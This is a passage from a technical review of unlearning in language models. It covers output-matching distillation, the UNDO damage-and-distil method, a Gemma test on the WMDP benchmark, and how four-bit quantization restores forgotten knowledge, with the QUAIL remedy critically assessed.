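All these methods measure success by a model's outputs. Lee and colleagues tested whether matching perfect outputs would be enough to remove a capability. They trained an oracle, a model that had never seen the material to be forgotten, and used it as the teacher. Real developers don't have such a model, but using one gives output matching the best chance of working.

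In the language experiment, the original model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a 300-million-parameter model had learned all four operations, while its oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. Two students then learned to match each oracle by minimizing forward KL divergence on text that included the forget set. One student started as the original model, and the other had the same architecture but started from random weights. For both students, the divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero.

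As a relearning test, they then briefly fine-tuned all the models on the forget set and measured how quickly the removed capability returned. The student that started from the original model's weights relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle. The student that started from random weights relearned at nearly the oracle's speed.

Both students matched the same teacher on the same text, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The original's weights already contained what the model needed for Korean. Training could hide this ability from the outputs with fairly small changes, and a little more training could bring it back. In the repair of quantized models, internal differences behind matching outputs could leave a student less able than it looked. Such differences have a more serious consequence here, since the student is more able than it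 looks.

A relearning test is hard to pass, and not every developer needs to pass one. Hiding the capability may be enough if users can only send prompts to a hosted model, but it isn't enough if the model is open-weight or customers can fine-tune it.

### Suppress, damage and distil

The result with the random student suggests a practical method in which a developer replaces the oracle with a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted capability with each of three existing methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student. The student kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. On forget-set text, a well-suppressed teacher gives nearly uninformative probabilities, so a student that starts with no knowledge of Korean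 can learn little of it from the teacher.

Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which destroys only part of what the weights contain:

1. They suppress the capability in the original model with an existing unlearning method. The result serves as the teacher.
2. They copy the teacher and damage every weight matrix in the copy, which becomes the student.
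3. They distil the teacher into the student with forward KL on general, unlabelled text, until the student regains at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pre-training data once.

The damage follows the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

where the noise has the distribution normally used to initialise a network. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student is completely random. In the main comparison α was 0.6 and β was 0.1. A weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 then becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Nearly all of this change comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers found that shrinking without any noise can also work.

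More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took longer to repair. The removal of Korean became steadily more robust as α increased, and the benefit was noticeable even at 0.2. Removing multiplication and division required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Two other methods designed to resist relearning, SAM and RepNoise, lost much of their effect when the test ran longer.

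### Why the original can't be the teacher here

The original model was usually the best teacher for repairing quantized models, but using it in UNDO's last step would train the student to recover the capability that the earlier steps suppressed. That step has no forget loss, so a perfect student would copy its teacher completely. The teacher has to be the suppressed model because it is the only available model whose outputs show the wanted combination of abilities.

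If the original model remains the teacher, removing the unwanted subject from the distillation text might not keep the capability out of the student. A teacher that still has a capability can pass on much of it through related examples, as happened with the digit 3 in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. This approach would also bring back the problem of filtering an enormous corpus.

The original model is still used in the first step, which suppresses the unwanted ability. When Lee and colleagues applied maximum-entropy unlearning to a larger model, their retain term was the KL divergence from the frozen original on the retain set. This term protects useful abilities during suppression, and the suppressed model then becomes the teacher.

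Any damage from the unlearning step passes to the final student. One unlearning method, RMU, left the arithmetic model with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. Another, maximum entropy, left it with 80 percent and 1.3 percent respectively. Distillation from the RMU model gave less robust results, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its worse initial trade-off between keeping the first pair of skills and removing the second.

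### A test on Gemma

The small models had to forget an unusually large share of what they had learned: half their language data, or a whole branch of arithmetic. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-2B and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They chose a gentler setting, with α at 0.25 and no noise.

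UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, with both of the unlearning methods it was combined with. But the models scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to relearning, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had on the small models.

The amount of distillation is a likely reason. At α = 0.6, the small models needed about 35 percent of their pre-training text to recover from the damage in the language experiment and 20 percent in the arithmetic one. Gemma had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers could afford to distil on 300 million, or 0.015 percent of that. With so little text, heavier damage was impossible to repair:

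| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 on four-choice questions. Lee and colleagues expect a company with more computing power and the original training data to do better. That is plausible given the results on small models, but the Gemma experiment doesn't test it. UNDO is most attractive to a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, since suppressing the capability first adds little to the cost.

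### When rounding restores what was removed

Quantization can also accidentally restore forgotten knowledge, much as it can weaken refusals (discussed in an earlier section). *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) explains that unlearning usually changes each weight very little, partly because the retain term discourages large changes, and that rounding can erase these small changes.

Suppose a format rounds every weight between 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.35, and every weight between 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.25. Unlearning moves one weight from 0.3412 to 0.3409. Both values round to 0.35, so the quantized weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. A weight that moves from 0.3001 to 0.2998 crosses a boundary, so its quantized value changes from 0.35 to 0.25. But a change of 0.0003 crosses a boundary only if the weight starts within 0.0003 of the boundary it moves toward, which is true of about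 one weight in 330.

Mishra and Mehreen measured how much removal changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned a set of BBC news articles. They removed some of the articles by gradient ascent, with ordinary training on other articles as the retain term. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average, while adjacent four-bit values were 0.268 apart. After rounding to four bits, at least 99.94 percent of the weights were identical to those of the rounded original.

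That step size comes from using one range for the whole model. Formats with block scales, such as NVFP4, have much finer steps. Even with steps of 0.01, a change of 0.00003 would move only about one weight in 330 across a boundary.

Their remedy, QUAIL, adds a loss that pushes the student's logits away from the original's on the forget set:

hinge loss = average over tokens of max(0, 0.5 − |student's logit − original's logit|)

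The penalty is 0.3 for a logit that has moved by 0.2, and zero for one that has moved by 0.5 or more. Unlike an anchor, this term penalises the student for staying too close to the original. The idea is that larger changes in the logits require larger changes in the weights, which rounding is less likely to erase.

Both parts of that reasoning can fail. Adding 0.5 to every logit fully satisfies the loss but leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. And many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the logits, even if rounding then erases every one of them.

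Each cell below gives the score before and after four-bit rounding. The scores measure how closely the model's text matches the real articles or the correct answers, so the first two columns should be low and the last one high.

| Model | Copies forgotten text | Knows forgotten facts | Knows retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2 → 36.2 | 64.4 → 54.4 | 53.9 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
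| With a retain term | 0.0 → 24.4 | 24.3 → 49.5 | 0.7 → 49.0 |
| With a retain term and QUAIL | 0.0 → 24.2 | 20.5 → 47.4 | 12.7 → 45.6 |

Rounding brought back most of what the model trained with the retain term had forgotten. It also repaired that model's knowledge of the retained articles, which the unlearning had nearly wiped out. With gradient ascent and no retain term, the forgotten material stayed forgotten after rounding, but only because the unlearning had destroyed the model.

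Mishra and Mehreen's figures don't support their conclusion that QUAIL substantially reduces this recovery. The row for QUAIL reports only the setting, out of ten, with which the model copied the least forgotten text after rounding, and it is practically the same as the row without QUAIL. The other nine scored between 24.8 and 37.0 on that measure, all worse than leaving out the hinge loss.

Quantization-aware distillation may be a better remedy, with the unlearned 16-bit model as the teacher and both the forget and retain sets as calibration text. The loss would then act on the rounded weights' outputs, and training would continue until enough weights had crossed a rounding boundary to change those outputs. The original model is the usual teacher for a quantized model, but using it here would help the forgotten knowledge return. Mishra and Mehreen haven't tried training through simulated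 rounding. Even if it worked, the oracle experiment suggests that matching the unlearned model's outputs would hide the knowledge without making it hard to relearn.
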